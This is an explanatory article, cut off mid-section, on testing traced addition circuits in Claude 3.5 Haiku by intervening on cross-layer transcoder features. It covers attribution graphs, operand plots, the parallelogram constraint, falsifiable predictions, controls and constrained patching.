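# Testing traced arithmetic circuits by intervening on transcoder features

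## What a traced addition circuit claims

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. One of its methods, circuit tracing, examines a single output at a time. A researcher gives a language model a prompt, records the internal activity behind the next word, and draws a diagram, called an attribution graph, of which internal parts influenced which others. Researchers compute this graph from a substitute for the model, whose parts are easier to read but which may compute the answer differently. They therefore need to test the graph on the original model, by changing the parts it picks out and checking whether the rest of the computation shifts as the graph implies.

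Adding small numbers suits this kind of test. The right answer is always known, and if both numbers run from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 problems, few enough to run them all.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, sets out the method and uses the prompt "calc: 36+59=" as one of its examples. It traces the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model from October 2024, and in 18L, a small 18-layer research model. The prompt includes the prefix "calc:" because 18L adds much better with it. Haiku's top answer is correct on 100% of prompts of this form, and 18L's on 98.6%. The two models contain similar families of addition features, but those in 18L are less precise, which may be why it makes more errors. The graph below is from Haiku, where the patterns are clearer.

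### Features and transcoders

Haiku is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and keeps a long vector, the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions. In an addition problem, they have to carry information about 36 and 59 to the "=" sign, because the model predicts the answer there. The other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), work on each position separately and pass its vector through many simple units called neurons.

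A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so explaining the answer neuron by neuron gives a confusing result. The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons.

A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input. It uses a much larger set of units, called features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token. Many features respond to something a person can describe, such as "this number ends in 6". An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also yields readable features, but it reconstructs a set of activations from those same activations. It can show what the model represents at some point in the network, whereas a transcoder also approximates how the MLP turns its input into its output, which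 a circuit diagram needs to include.

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ. The activations a(ℓ) of the features at that layer are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

where W_enc(ℓ) is the encoder, a matrix with one row of weights per feature. The product gives each feature a score, its pre-activation. JumpReLU leaves the score alone if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ then adds up contributions from the features at that layer and every earlier one:

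ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Each decoder W_dec turns feature activations back into a vector that can be added to the residual stream. A feature in layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for each layer from 3 to the last.

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output y(ℓ), summed over layers, plus the sparsity penalty. The penalty rises with a feature's activation and with the size of its decoder vectors. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The largest for 18L has 10 million, with about 88 active.

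A per-layer transcoder is the simpler alternative to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features write only to the layer they read from, which tends to make graphs longer. When a model amplifies the same information over several layers, a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature at each layer, while a CLT can represent the whole process with one feature. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

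### From features to a graph

The replacement model is the original model (the underlying model) with the output of every MLP replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. It runs on its own, but its errors feed into later layers and accumulate there. With the largest CLT for 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the underlying model's on 50% of a set of text prompts. They had excluded easy cases by restricting the set to tokens that 18L predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that disagrees with the underlying model on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

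They correct the substitute for one prompt at a time. They run the underlying model on "calc: 36+59=" and record all its internal values. At each layer and token position, they compute the error, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), and add it to the CLT's output as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns (which determine how much each position draws from each other position) and the denominators the model uses to normalise its vectors fixed at their recorded values. The result is the local replacement model. On that one prompt, its activations and output match those of the underlying model exactly.

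Holding those quantities fixed has a second use. It makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. If the source feature doubles, its contribution to the target's pre-activation doubles too, and the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. This is why a simple number can go on each arrow of the graph. For a source feature s and a target t, the edge weight is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

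where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. To get w(s→t), one adds up every direct route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, through the residual stream and through attention, leaving out any route that passes through another feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an "ends in 6" feature has activation 4 and its connection to some later feature has strength 0.5. The arrow between them then carries a weight of 2. The pre-activation of any feature is the sum of the weights on its incoming arrows, so the graph gives a complete account of where each feature's activity came from, at least inside the local replacement model.

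The graph has four kinds of node. The inputs are token embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens of the prompt. The intermediate nodes are active features, and the outputs are candidate next tokens. There is also one error node for each chunk of MLP output that the CLT failed to reconstruct. Error nodes represent the part of the computation that the graph does not explain, and they have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones.

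The graph shows that information about 59 reached the "=" position and which features it affected there. It does not show why the model attended to 59, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

Such a graph can have a very large number of edges, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically reducing the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so they sort these by hand into supernodes, groups of features that play a similar role on that prompt, and draw one box per group. They tried to automate the sorting, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. The diagram that readers see is therefore a simplified version of the raw graph, and it depends partly on a person's judgement of which features belong together.

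### The path from 36 and 59 to 95

At the operand token 36, the graph has features for the last digit (the number ends in 6), the rough size (near 30) and the exact number. The operand token 59 has features for "ends in 9", "near 59" and 59 itself. Attention brings this information to the "=" sign, where most of the computation takes place. Other features there respond to what the model has to add, such as "add something that ends in 9" or "add something near 57". Ameisen and colleagues call these add-function features. The term "operand feature" covers both these and the features on the number tokens, since each responds to a property of one operand.

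The computation then splits. On the ones-digit path, operand features for 6 and 9 feed a feature written _6 + _9, where the underscore stands for any leading digits. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This lookup-table feature works like one entry in a memorised addition table. It feeds a sum feature, "sum = _5", which is active when the total ends in 5.

The magnitude paths estimate the total without computing its last digit. On the more precise path, an "add something near 57" feature feeds a lookup-table feature for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which feeds a sum feature for totals near 92. A coarser path runs through lookup-table features such as "near 40 plus near 50". The features labeled 57 and 92 respond over ranges that include 59 and 95, which is why they are active for 36 + 59 = 95.

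The paths combine at the end, where "near 92" and "ends in 5" together activate a feature for totals that end in 95, and the model outputs 95. This can work because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. For instance, if the magnitude paths narrow the total to 88 through 97 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95.

Lookup-table features also act on the output directly, without going through a sum feature. For example, _6 + _9 raises the scores of all answers that end in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. In this respect the graph agrees with the findings of other groups, some of which catalogued neurons as a "bag of heuristics" while others used Fourier analysis to study how models represent numbers.

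Nothing in the simplified graph corresponds to carrying the one. A child at school adds 6 and 9, writes down 5 and carries 1 into the tens column, but in the graph the tens digit comes from the magnitude paths. In a companion study of Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It described the school method, including the carry. They also traced the answer 95 in that longer conversation and found the same operand, lookup-table and sum features as in the short prompt. If the graph is right, Haiku's account of its own arithmetic is wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text but learned to do addition by a separate process, so the two did not have to agree.

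### Operand plots

To label most features, a researcher looks at snippets of text on which the feature is strongly active and guesses what they have in common. Labels for addition features, such as "_6 + _9", have a much better basis, called an operand plot. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activation at the "=" sign. An operand plot shows a feature's activations on a 100 by 100 grid, with one operand along each side. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier drawn plots of this kind for neurons.

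The main kinds of feature have recognisable shapes:

| Kind of feature | When it is active | Shape on the grid | Example from 36+59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand (add-function) | One operand has some property | Horizontal or vertical stripes | add _9 |
| Lookup-table | One operand meets one condition and the other operand meets another | A lattice of points, or a blurred patch if the conditions are ranges | _6 + _9 |
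| Sum | The total has some property | Diagonal stripes | sum = _5 |

The diagonals appear because all pairs with the same total, such as 40 + 55 and 41 + 54, lie on one slanting line. "Sum = _5" produces a set of parallel lines, one for each total that ends in 5, and "sum near 92" produces one wide band.

On this set of problems, the plot completely describes the feature. Only a and b vary between prompts, so the feature's activation at "=" can depend only on those two numbers, and the grid shows its value for every pair. Such a complete description is rare in interpretability, and it matters for testing because a prediction about the effect of removing a "_6 + _9" feature is only as reliable as the feature's label.

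Checking labels against the grid seems to matter quite a lot in practice, given the mistakes that Ameisen and colleagues report from their own labelling. Going by text snippets alone, they mistook a _6 + _9 feature for a "sum = _5" feature, an easy error because in both cases the number that follows tends to end in 5. The grid immediately shows that the two differ on a problem like 31 + 24, where the total ends in 5 but neither operand ends in 6 or 9. They also had trouble telling apart low-precision features of different widths. If labels go wrong this easily for arithmetic, labels for vaguer subjects, where nobody can draw the grid, call for caution.

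Some features don't fit the scheme. A few are active on the "=" sign of most of the 10,000 prompts. Others have strange mixed patterns and tend to have less influence on the output. Some conditions specify an exact last digit, while others allow ranges up to 50 wide. Conditions can depend on absolute size or on the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100.

The operand plot is complete only for prompts of this form. The _6 + _9 feature is also active in text that isn't written as a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in academic citations, for example one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.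 These examples make the label more believable because the feature seems to track the addition itself and not the look of the prompt.

### Why there has to be a middle step

Ameisen and colleagues argue briefly that no feature can compute "the sum is 5" directly from the operands in one step, which would explain why the model uses lookup-table features.

A feature computes its pre-activation by adding up its inputs. If the only inputs are operand features, some of the total comes from the first number, some comes from the second, and there may be a constant. Write f(x+y) for the pre-activation on the problem "x+y". Then

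f(x+y) = p(x) + q(y) + c

for some functions p and q and a constant c. Mathematicians call such a function affine in the two operands' contributions: there is no term that depends on both at once. Now take two problems, x+y and z+w, and swap their second operands. The same four contributions appear in a different order, so the totals must be equal:

f(x+y) + f(z+w) = p(x) + q(y) + p(z) + q(w) + 2c = f(x+w) + f(z+y)

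This is called the parallelogram constraint because the four problems sit at the corners of a parallelogram on the operand plot. If the feature is active on both x+y and z+w, both pre-activations exceed its threshold, so their sum exceeds twice the threshold. The pre-activations on the two swapped problems have the same sum, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature is active on that problem.

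Apply this to a would-be "sum = 5" feature. It has to be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. Swapping the second operands gives 1+3 and 2+4, with totals of 4 and 6, and the feature has to be inactive on both. The constraint rules this out:

f(1+4) + f(2+3) = f(1+3) + f(2+4)

If the two terms on the left are both above the threshold, the two on the right cannot both be at or below it. So a feature that reads the operands directly and is active for every pair that sums to 5 must also be active on some problem whose answer is 4 or 6, whatever its weights. The argument treats attention and normalisation as the same across all four problems, which is a slight idealisation, but the difficulty does not depend on fine details of either.

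A lookup-table feature avoids this conflict because it only has to detect one pair of final digits. If a first operand ending in 6 contributes 1, a second operand ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active exactly when both conditions hold. It is therefore active on 36+59 and 16+29. Swapping the second operands gives 36+29 and 16+59, which also pair a 6 with a 9, so the feature should be active on those problems too.

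(Order makes this less simple. Lindsey and colleagues describe the traced feature as active whichever operand has the 6. Swap the second operands of 6+9 and 9+6 and the result is 6+6 and 9+9, on which a _6 + _9 feature should stay silent. So a feature that handles both orders cleanly needs some help from other features at the "=" sign, and the graph does have add-function features feeding the lookup tables.)

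Sum features are easy to build from lookup-table features. Five pairs of digits have a total that ends in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. A "sum = _5" feature can take input from lookup-table features for all these pairs and be active whenever any one of those features is. The constraint no longer applies because each lookup-table feature has already applied a threshold, so its activation isn't a plain sum of one contribution per operand.

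On the prompt 36+59, only _6 + _9 is available to feed "sum = _5" in Haiku's CLT, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined connections that do not depend on the prompt. They took features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems and computed how strongly each one's decoder vectors align with the encoder vectors of later features. "Sum = _5" receives input from many last-digit lookup tables, including _8 + _7 and _4 + _1. The _6 + _9 feature, in turn, feeds sum features for totals that end in 15, 25 and so on, which presumably become active only when a matching magnitude feature is also active. The graph for 36+59 is thus a small piece of a larger addition table. The prompt-independent weights map this table only partially because they leave out any influence that travels through attention.

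The parallelogram argument is a good reason to expect some intermediate step in any network built like this one, but it does not establish that the underlying model uses the particular features the CLT found. The CLT also adds up inputs and applies a threshold, so it has the same constraint and would need intermediate features of its own, whatever the original MLPs do.

### What kind of evidence a graph is

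The local replacement model is guaranteed to reproduce Haiku's output exactly, because error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss, so the match is not evidence that the graph explains the output. Suppose an MLP produces the value 10 on this prompt and the transcoder reconstructs 7. The error term is then 3, and 7 + 3 = 10. If the transcoder had reconstructed 0, the error term would have been 10 and the match would still be exact, but the graph would attribute everything to error nodes and explain nothing.

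The original model and the local replacement model can give different outputs once the input changes. Suppose that reducing the input to that MLP lowers its true output from 10 to 4 but lowers the transcoder's reconstruction only from 7 to 6. The error term stays fixed at 3, its value in the original run, so the local replacement model gives 6 + 3 = 9. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it farther away. Exact agreement is guaranteed only when nothing is perturbed, so one has to measure how similarly the two models respond to a perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues call this similarity mechanistic faithfulness.

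The graph for 36+59 is a hypothesis that certain features matter for Haiku's answer, that they act on one another in a certain order, and that the ones-digit path and the magnitude paths depend little on each other. Any of these claims could hold in the local replacement model and fail in Haiku. For example, Haiku may have another route to the last digit that the CLT missed and that sits inside the error nodes. Or the individual arrows might be correct while a longer chain is not. Lindsey and colleagues specifically warn that an effect passing through several features in the graph may not exist in the underlying model.

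Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are the successes. Addition is among the clearest of these, so it is a favourable case for the method. If a traced circuit failed its tests on addition, traced circuits would be hard to trust elsewhere. Passing would be limited evidence about other prompts, because addition is where the features are easiest to read.

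## Writing predictions that an intervention can refute

In an intervention, the researcher changes the activation of chosen features inside the original model while it processes a prompt, then looks at what else changes. Almost any large disturbance will make a model add badly, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the graph for 36+59 is right. The result is much more informative if the researcher decides in advance what should change, what should stay the same and which outcomes would count against the graph.

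Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with another example that Anthropic traced in Haiku, a prompt for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has a "Texas" feature on the way to the answer "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld argue that the graph was only a hypothesis until this swap. The swap could have refuted it, because exchanging one state for another would probably not have produced "Sacramento" if Haiku had gone straight from Dallas to Austin without representing the state. They also caution that the swapped features still belong to the transcoder, even though the answer comes from the original model.

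### Four grades of prediction

Predictions from a graph vary in how easily they could turn out wrong. The table gives four grades of prediction for 36 + 59 = 95, from weakest to strongest. The swap in the last row assumes that Haiku's CLT has a lookup-table feature for _4 + _9.

| Grade | Intervention | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream features fall | Suppress "ends in 6" on the token 36 | _6 + _9, "sum = _5" and the feature for totals ending in 95 all fall | One of them keeps its activation |
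| The other pathway stays intact | Suppress "ends in 6" on the token 36 | "Near 36 plus near 60" and "near 92" barely change | They fall too |
| Only the predicted digit changes | Suppress "ends in 6" on the token 36 | The answer is still in the nineties but no longer ends in 5 | 95, or a number such as 47 |
| The output becomes one named number | Replace _6 + _9 with _4 + _9 | 93 | Any other answer |

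A fall in downstream features is weak evidence because many kinds of damage would cause it and because, as explained below, part of the fall is nearly guaranteed.

An intact magnitude pathway rules out general damage, but this result counts only alongside a clear fall on the ones-digit path, because the magnitude features would also stay intact if the intervention did nothing. Ameisen and colleagues used the same reasoning on a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group of features. They took this as confirmation that the two groups work in parallel.

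The digit-only prediction is about the answer itself, but it allows nine numbers. Suppose an intervention only scrambled the last digit, making Haiku equally likely to give any number from 90 to 99. The digit-only prediction would then be correct nine times in ten. A prediction of exactly 93 would be correct by chance one time in ten, and two such predictions from separate swaps would both be correct one time in a hundred.

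Suppression cannot reach the top grade by itself. It takes away support for answers that end in 5, and the new answer is then whichever remaining candidate has the most support from everything else in the model. The simplified graph shows what pushed Haiku towards 95. It does not rank 91 against 98, and those are the two answers that Haiku in fact gave when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed _9 and _6 respectively. (One could run the local replacement model with the feature suppressed and read off its answer, but this would be a forecast from the very substitute whose reliability is in doubt.)

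To predict the new answer's last digit, the researcher can suppress _6 + _9 and inject another lookup-table feature in its place. The new answer should then end in the last digit of the sum in the injected feature's label. Anthropic's researchers tried this on the *Polymer* citation. Replacing _6 + _9 with _9 + _9 should change the last digit of the year from 5 to 8, and Haiku answered 1998.

The replacement needs care because the predicted tens digit can depend on which totals the magnitude paths allow. If they allow 88 to 97, injecting _9 + _9 into 36+59 should give 88. If they allow 90 to 99, it should give 98. Ameisen and colleagues also found features for sums that start with 9, which would favour 98 if they were active here. A researcher who had not settled the range beforehand could count either answer as a success. Injecting _4 + _9 instead avoids this ambiguity, because 93 is the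 only number ending in 3 in either range.

A well-chosen swap could also distinguish the traced circuit from the method taught in school. Like _4 + _9, _1 + _2 gives a total ending in 3, but it produces no carry. If the magnitude paths set the tens digit, as in the graph, replacing _6 + _9 with _1 + _2 should still give 93. If Haiku instead computed a carry along with the last digit, the swap would remove the carry, so the tens would add up to 3 + 5 = 8 and the answer would be 83.

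It also helps to decide beforehand what will count as a failure. An unchanged answer may mean that the graph is wrong, but it may also mean that the intervention was too weak or that the supernode left out features with the same function. The steering factor, which sets the intervention's strength, multiplies a feature's original activation, so 0 removes the feature and −1 reverses it. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, about completing an acronym, steering a supernode with a single feature had only a minor effect on the output at a factor of −1 but a visible one at −5. Someone who keeps raising the strength until the prediction comes true can no longer say what result would have refuted it.

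### Direct and knock-on effects

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed during their interventions, as they do when they build the graph. This is a problem for testing because, if the graph has a direct arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will lower B almost regardless of how the underlying model works. They describe this as getting the effect on B "for free".

This is because the researcher computes B's activation by comparing Haiku's residual stream with B's encoder vector and applying a threshold; B is not a component of Haiku itself. Suppressing A changes the residual stream by a known amount along A's decoder vectors. With attention frozen, that change travels to B through fixed linear steps, so B's activation falls by an amount the researcher could have calculated beforehand. Other MLPs between A and B might respond to the change and alter the result. Constrained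 patching, which fixes MLP outputs over a range of layers, prevents this if the range extends to the layer where B takes its input.

In this example with invented numbers, feature A has activation 4 and connects to feature B with weight 0.5. B also receives a constant input of 1, so B = 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. B connects to feature C with weight 1, and C receives a constant input of −1, so C = 3 − 1 = 2. B and C have thresholds of zero, so any negative result becomes 0.

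| Steering factor on A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no intervention) | 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.5 × (−4) + 1 = −1, so 0 | 0 − 1 = −1, so 0 |

The fall in B, from 3 to 1 or to 0, is almost no evidence about whether the graph is right, because it follows from the vectors that define A and B.

The fall in C does test the graph. A has no direct arrow to C in this example, so C can fall only if something in the underlying model responds to the change at B. The model's own MLP at B's layer receives an altered input, and for C to drop to 0, this MLP has to write less in the direction of B's decoder vector, just as the transcoder would. If the MLP's output does not respond to the change, the readings at a factor of 0 will be B = 1 and C = 2. The arrow from A to B will then have passed the test perfectly, but the chain from A through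 B to C will have failed.

In this example, a factor of −1 gives the same prediction for C as a factor of 0, because C cannot fall any further. A milder intervention would better test the size of the effect. At a factor of 0.5, A is 2, B is 2 and C should be exactly 1, which is easier to refute than a prediction that C will go down.

Cross-layer features write to many layers, so A may also have a direct arrow to C. Suppose this arrow has weight 0.25 and the constant input to C is −2, so C still starts at 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Removing A takes away the direct contribution of 1 and lowers C to 1, even if the underlying model's MLP does not respond. Only a fall below 1 is evidence for the route through B. A prediction about C should state how much of the fall the direct arrow would cause by itself.

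For 36+59, A could be "ends in 6", B could be _6 + _9 and C could be "sum = _5". Suppressing "ends in 6" is almost guaranteed to lower _6 + _9, so the test is whether "sum = _5" also falls and the last digit of Haiku's answer changes. If the researcher suppresses _6 + _9 instead, the fall in "sum = _5" is almost guaranteed too, and the informative results come from later features and the answer. Even the effect on the answer is partly direct, because _6 + _9 has its own arrows to answers that end in 5. Intervening near the start of the path therefore tests more of the circuit than intervening near the end.

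Checking single arrows is more useful when the arrows are approximations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes such graphs for whole conversations, built from sparse autoencoder features. For 300 held-out conversations, it compared the strengths of the 40 strongest cross-layer arrows in each graph with the measured change in the target's pre-activation. Stronger arrows generally had larger effects, but the correlation weakened as conversations grew longer. Even a perfect correlation for single arrows would not show whether a chain of several arrows holds.

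### Checking labels before predicting

Each of these predictions relies on the features' labels. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a _6 + _9 feature for "sum = _5". This mistake might go unnoticed on 36 + 59, where both kinds of feature are active and favour answers that end in 5. But on 31 + 24 = 55, a researcher who trusted the label would expect suppressing the feature to change the final 5. A _6 + _9 feature has activation 0 on this problem, and multiplying 0 by any steering factor leaves 0. Haiku would still answer 55, and the researcher would blame the graph for an error in the label.

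The wrong label would also put the feature in the wrong place in the chain. A true "sum = _5" feature comes after the lookup tables, so suppressing it should not change the _6 + _9 feature, but suppressing the _6 + _9 feature should lower the activation of "sum = _5".

Researchers usually judge a label based on text examples by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Šekrst and Geld describe how a label can do well on this measure by capturing something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, and may then fail on new data. The operand plot avoids this problem for two-digit addition because it covers every case. It also shows the range of a magnitude feature such as "near 92", which determines whether a swap should give 88 or 98.

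An operand plot shows when a feature is active, not what it does to the answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how much the two can differ. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model, and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model has to continue with a year later than 1711. For each influential feature, the researchers compared the text that activated it most strongly with a heatmap of the feature's effect on every possible answer, for every possible starting year.

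The text examples and the heatmap often did not match. The text examples for one feature suggested that it picked out the largest year in a sequence, but in the heatmap it strongly promoted years ending in numbers above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711, although its text examples included many other numbers. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch. One possible reason is that the heatmap shows each feature in isolation, while in the model the features interact. For addition, a researcher should look at the operand plot to see where a feature is active and at its effect on the scores of number tokens to see which answers it promotes. If the two suggest different labels, it is too early to predict a specific number.

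### Controls

A correct prediction still needs a control, because a different intervention of the same strength might have produced the same result. Three controls are especially useful for addition.

The simplest test is to suppress features from the other pathway. Suppressing "near 30" on the token 36 should lower the magnitude features and leave "sum = _5" intact. If the answer changes, it should still be a number ending in 5, such as 85 or 75. Together with the test on "ends in 6", this gives a prediction for each pathway, and an intervention that harms arithmetic in general will contradict at least one of them.

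A control with random features tests whether the labels matter. The random features should be active on the prompt, because multiplying an inactive feature does nothing. They should also match the chosen features in number, layer and the size of the change they make to the residual stream.

No one seems to have reported such a control for traced addition circuits, but Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran one on factual questions. They tried to change the answer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, from one entity to another, such as from one state capital to another. They suppressed features labelled for the original entity and amplified features labelled for the target. For comparison, they drew random features in the same numbers from the same layers, excluding any in a relevant supernode. They also tried features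 with high influence in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels.

Across 2,450 swaps between US states, the labelled features produced the target capital in 72.8% of cases, the high-influence features in 4.2% and the random features in 0.7%. Success varied with the type of question. For questions about who wrote a book, the labelled features succeeded in 77.8% of cases and the random features in none, but for questions about who painted a picture, the rates were 18.9% and 1.1%. Birardi and Paulo left attention free to change, so none of these effects could have come from freezing it.

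In three of their four subject areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but did not redirect the model to the target. Judged by suppression alone, the random features would have looked like the better explanation. The same could happen in a test of addition, so a fall in the score for 95 is poor evidence for a traced circuit unless the test also shows that random features cause a smaller fall.

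Controls should also get the same number of attempts as the main test, because trying several settings and keeping the best result makes success more likely for any set of features. Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of features and several steering strengths for each pair and counted the best result, but they allowed the random features a similar search. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

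The remaining control uses held-out operand pairs, which played no part in choosing the features. From 0 to 99, ten numbers end in 6 and ten end in 9. Counting both orders, 200 problems pair a final 6 with a final 9, and excluding 36+59 leaves 199. The same swap to _4 + _9 should change the answer to 16+29 from 45 to 43 and the answer to 46+19 from 65 to 63. A researcher could then report how often the predicted number appears, rather than a single success or failure from one prompt.

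Ameisen and colleagues report one of these three controls for addition, the comparison between pathways, in both directions for the prompt 36+59. They do not report a random-feature control or a test on held-out pairs. The *Polymer* swap comes closest to a held-out test because it uses the same lookup-table feature in a new setting, but it is a single example.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a broader test on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Removing 87 addition features from one layer cut accuracy on addition problems from about 94% to 30.6%. The test covers many operand pairs, but a fall in accuracy does not show whether the errors were in the digit that the features' labels would predict. The study does use random directions as a baseline, but for the separate question of how closely the features line up with the part of the layer's output that carries the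 sum.

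## Carrying out an intervention on transcoder features

Researchers intervene on a transcoder feature by changing the output of Haiku's MLPs, which the features reconstruct, because the feature itself is not a component of Haiku. If the transcoder attributes part of an MLP's output to an "ends in 6" feature, subtracting that part from the MLP's actual output removes the feature's contribution and leaves the rest unchanged.

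The method of Ameisen and colleagues comes down to seven steps:

1. Run the model on the unchanged prompt (the clean run). Store the MLP outputs, the attention patterns, every feature's activation and the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
2. Choose a supernode, and the token position at which to change each of its features.
3. Choose the steering factor, M.
4. Choose the range of layers in which to change MLP outputs.
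5. Compute the changed outputs for those layers and put them in place of the originals.
6. Run the rest of the model from the last layer in the range.
7. Record the activations of later features and the new probabilities, and compare them with the stored ones.

The position matters because the same feature can be active on several tokens. For 36+59, the "ends in 6" features to suppress are on the token 36, while _6 + _9 is at the "=" sign. Ameisen and colleagues also generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. If one member raised "sum = _5" and another lowered it, suppressing both might leave "sum = _5" unchanged, making the result hard to interpret.

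In the last step, they add up the activations in each later supernode and report the total as a fraction of its original value. A test that predicts a particular digit also needs the probabilities of all the number tokens. If the intervention made 93 much more likely but still slightly less likely than 95, the top answer alone would not show the change.

### The change to each MLP output

Let a be a feature's activation in the clean run and W_dec(ℓ) its decoder vector for layer ℓ. In the clean run, the feature contributes a · W_dec(ℓ) to the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. Steering makes the contribution M · a · W_dec(ℓ), so the MLP output changes by the difference:

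Δ(ℓ) = M · a · W_dec(ℓ) − a · W_dec(ℓ) = (M − 1) · a · W_dec(ℓ)

As an invented example, suppose a is 4, the decoder vector is (0.5, −0.25) and the clean MLP output is (3, 1). Real vectors have far more entries, but the arithmetic is the same for each one.

| M | (M − 1) · a | Change to the MLP output | New MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no intervention) | 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 0 | −4 | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) |
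| −1 | −8 | (−4, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| −5 | −24 | (−12, 6) | (−9, 7) |

A factor of −1 therefore changes the MLP output twice as much as removing the feature does, and a factor of −5 changes it six times as much. The researcher adds the change to the true MLP output, so the transcoder's reconstruction error stays the same. For a supernode, the change is the sum of its features' changes.

To inject an inactive feature, such as _4 + _9 on 36+59, the researcher must pick an activation v for it, and the change is v · W_dec(ℓ).

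### Double counting

With a per-layer transcoder, intervening on a feature requires changing only one MLP output. Changing a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature at just one layer would test only part of an arrow in the graph, because the arrow's weight includes everything the source feature writes before the target reads its input.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid adding Δ(ℓ) at each layer as the model runs, because this can count the same effect twice. Their example is a feature in layer 1 that writes to layers 2 and 3. Suppose that when this feature is active, the underlying model's MLP in layer 2 writes 2 units of some signal, and the MLP in layer 3 reads this signal and writes 1.5 times as much, which is 3 units. The CLT learns to reproduce each layer's output, whatever caused it, so the feature contributes 2 units at layer 2 and 3 at layer 3. Removing the feature should bring both to zero.

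| | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 5 |
| Changes added during the run | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1.5 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |
| Changes made to the stored outputs | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |

When the researcher adds the changes during the run, the layer 3 MLP has already stopped writing the signal, because layer 2 no longer supplies it. Subtracting another 3 then pushes the signal below zero, so an intervention meant to remove the signal reverses it instead, as a steering factor of −0.6 should.

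The error can grow with every further layer. Suppose the MLP in layer 4 writes half of the total it reads, so it writes 2.5 in the clean run. Adding the changes during the run would make its output 0.5 × (−3) − 2.5 = −4. The total would then be −7, compared with 7.5 in the clean run, so the signal would be almost fully reversed.

If the two MLPs instead respond separately to the same earlier information, layer 3 still writes its 3 units after the change at layer 2, and subtracting 3 is correct. The researcher usually doesn't know which case applies to the underlying model, so the method has to work for both.

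### Constrained patching

In constrained patching, the researcher computes all the changed MLP outputs before the new run starts. For each layer in the range, the new output is the stored one plus the change:

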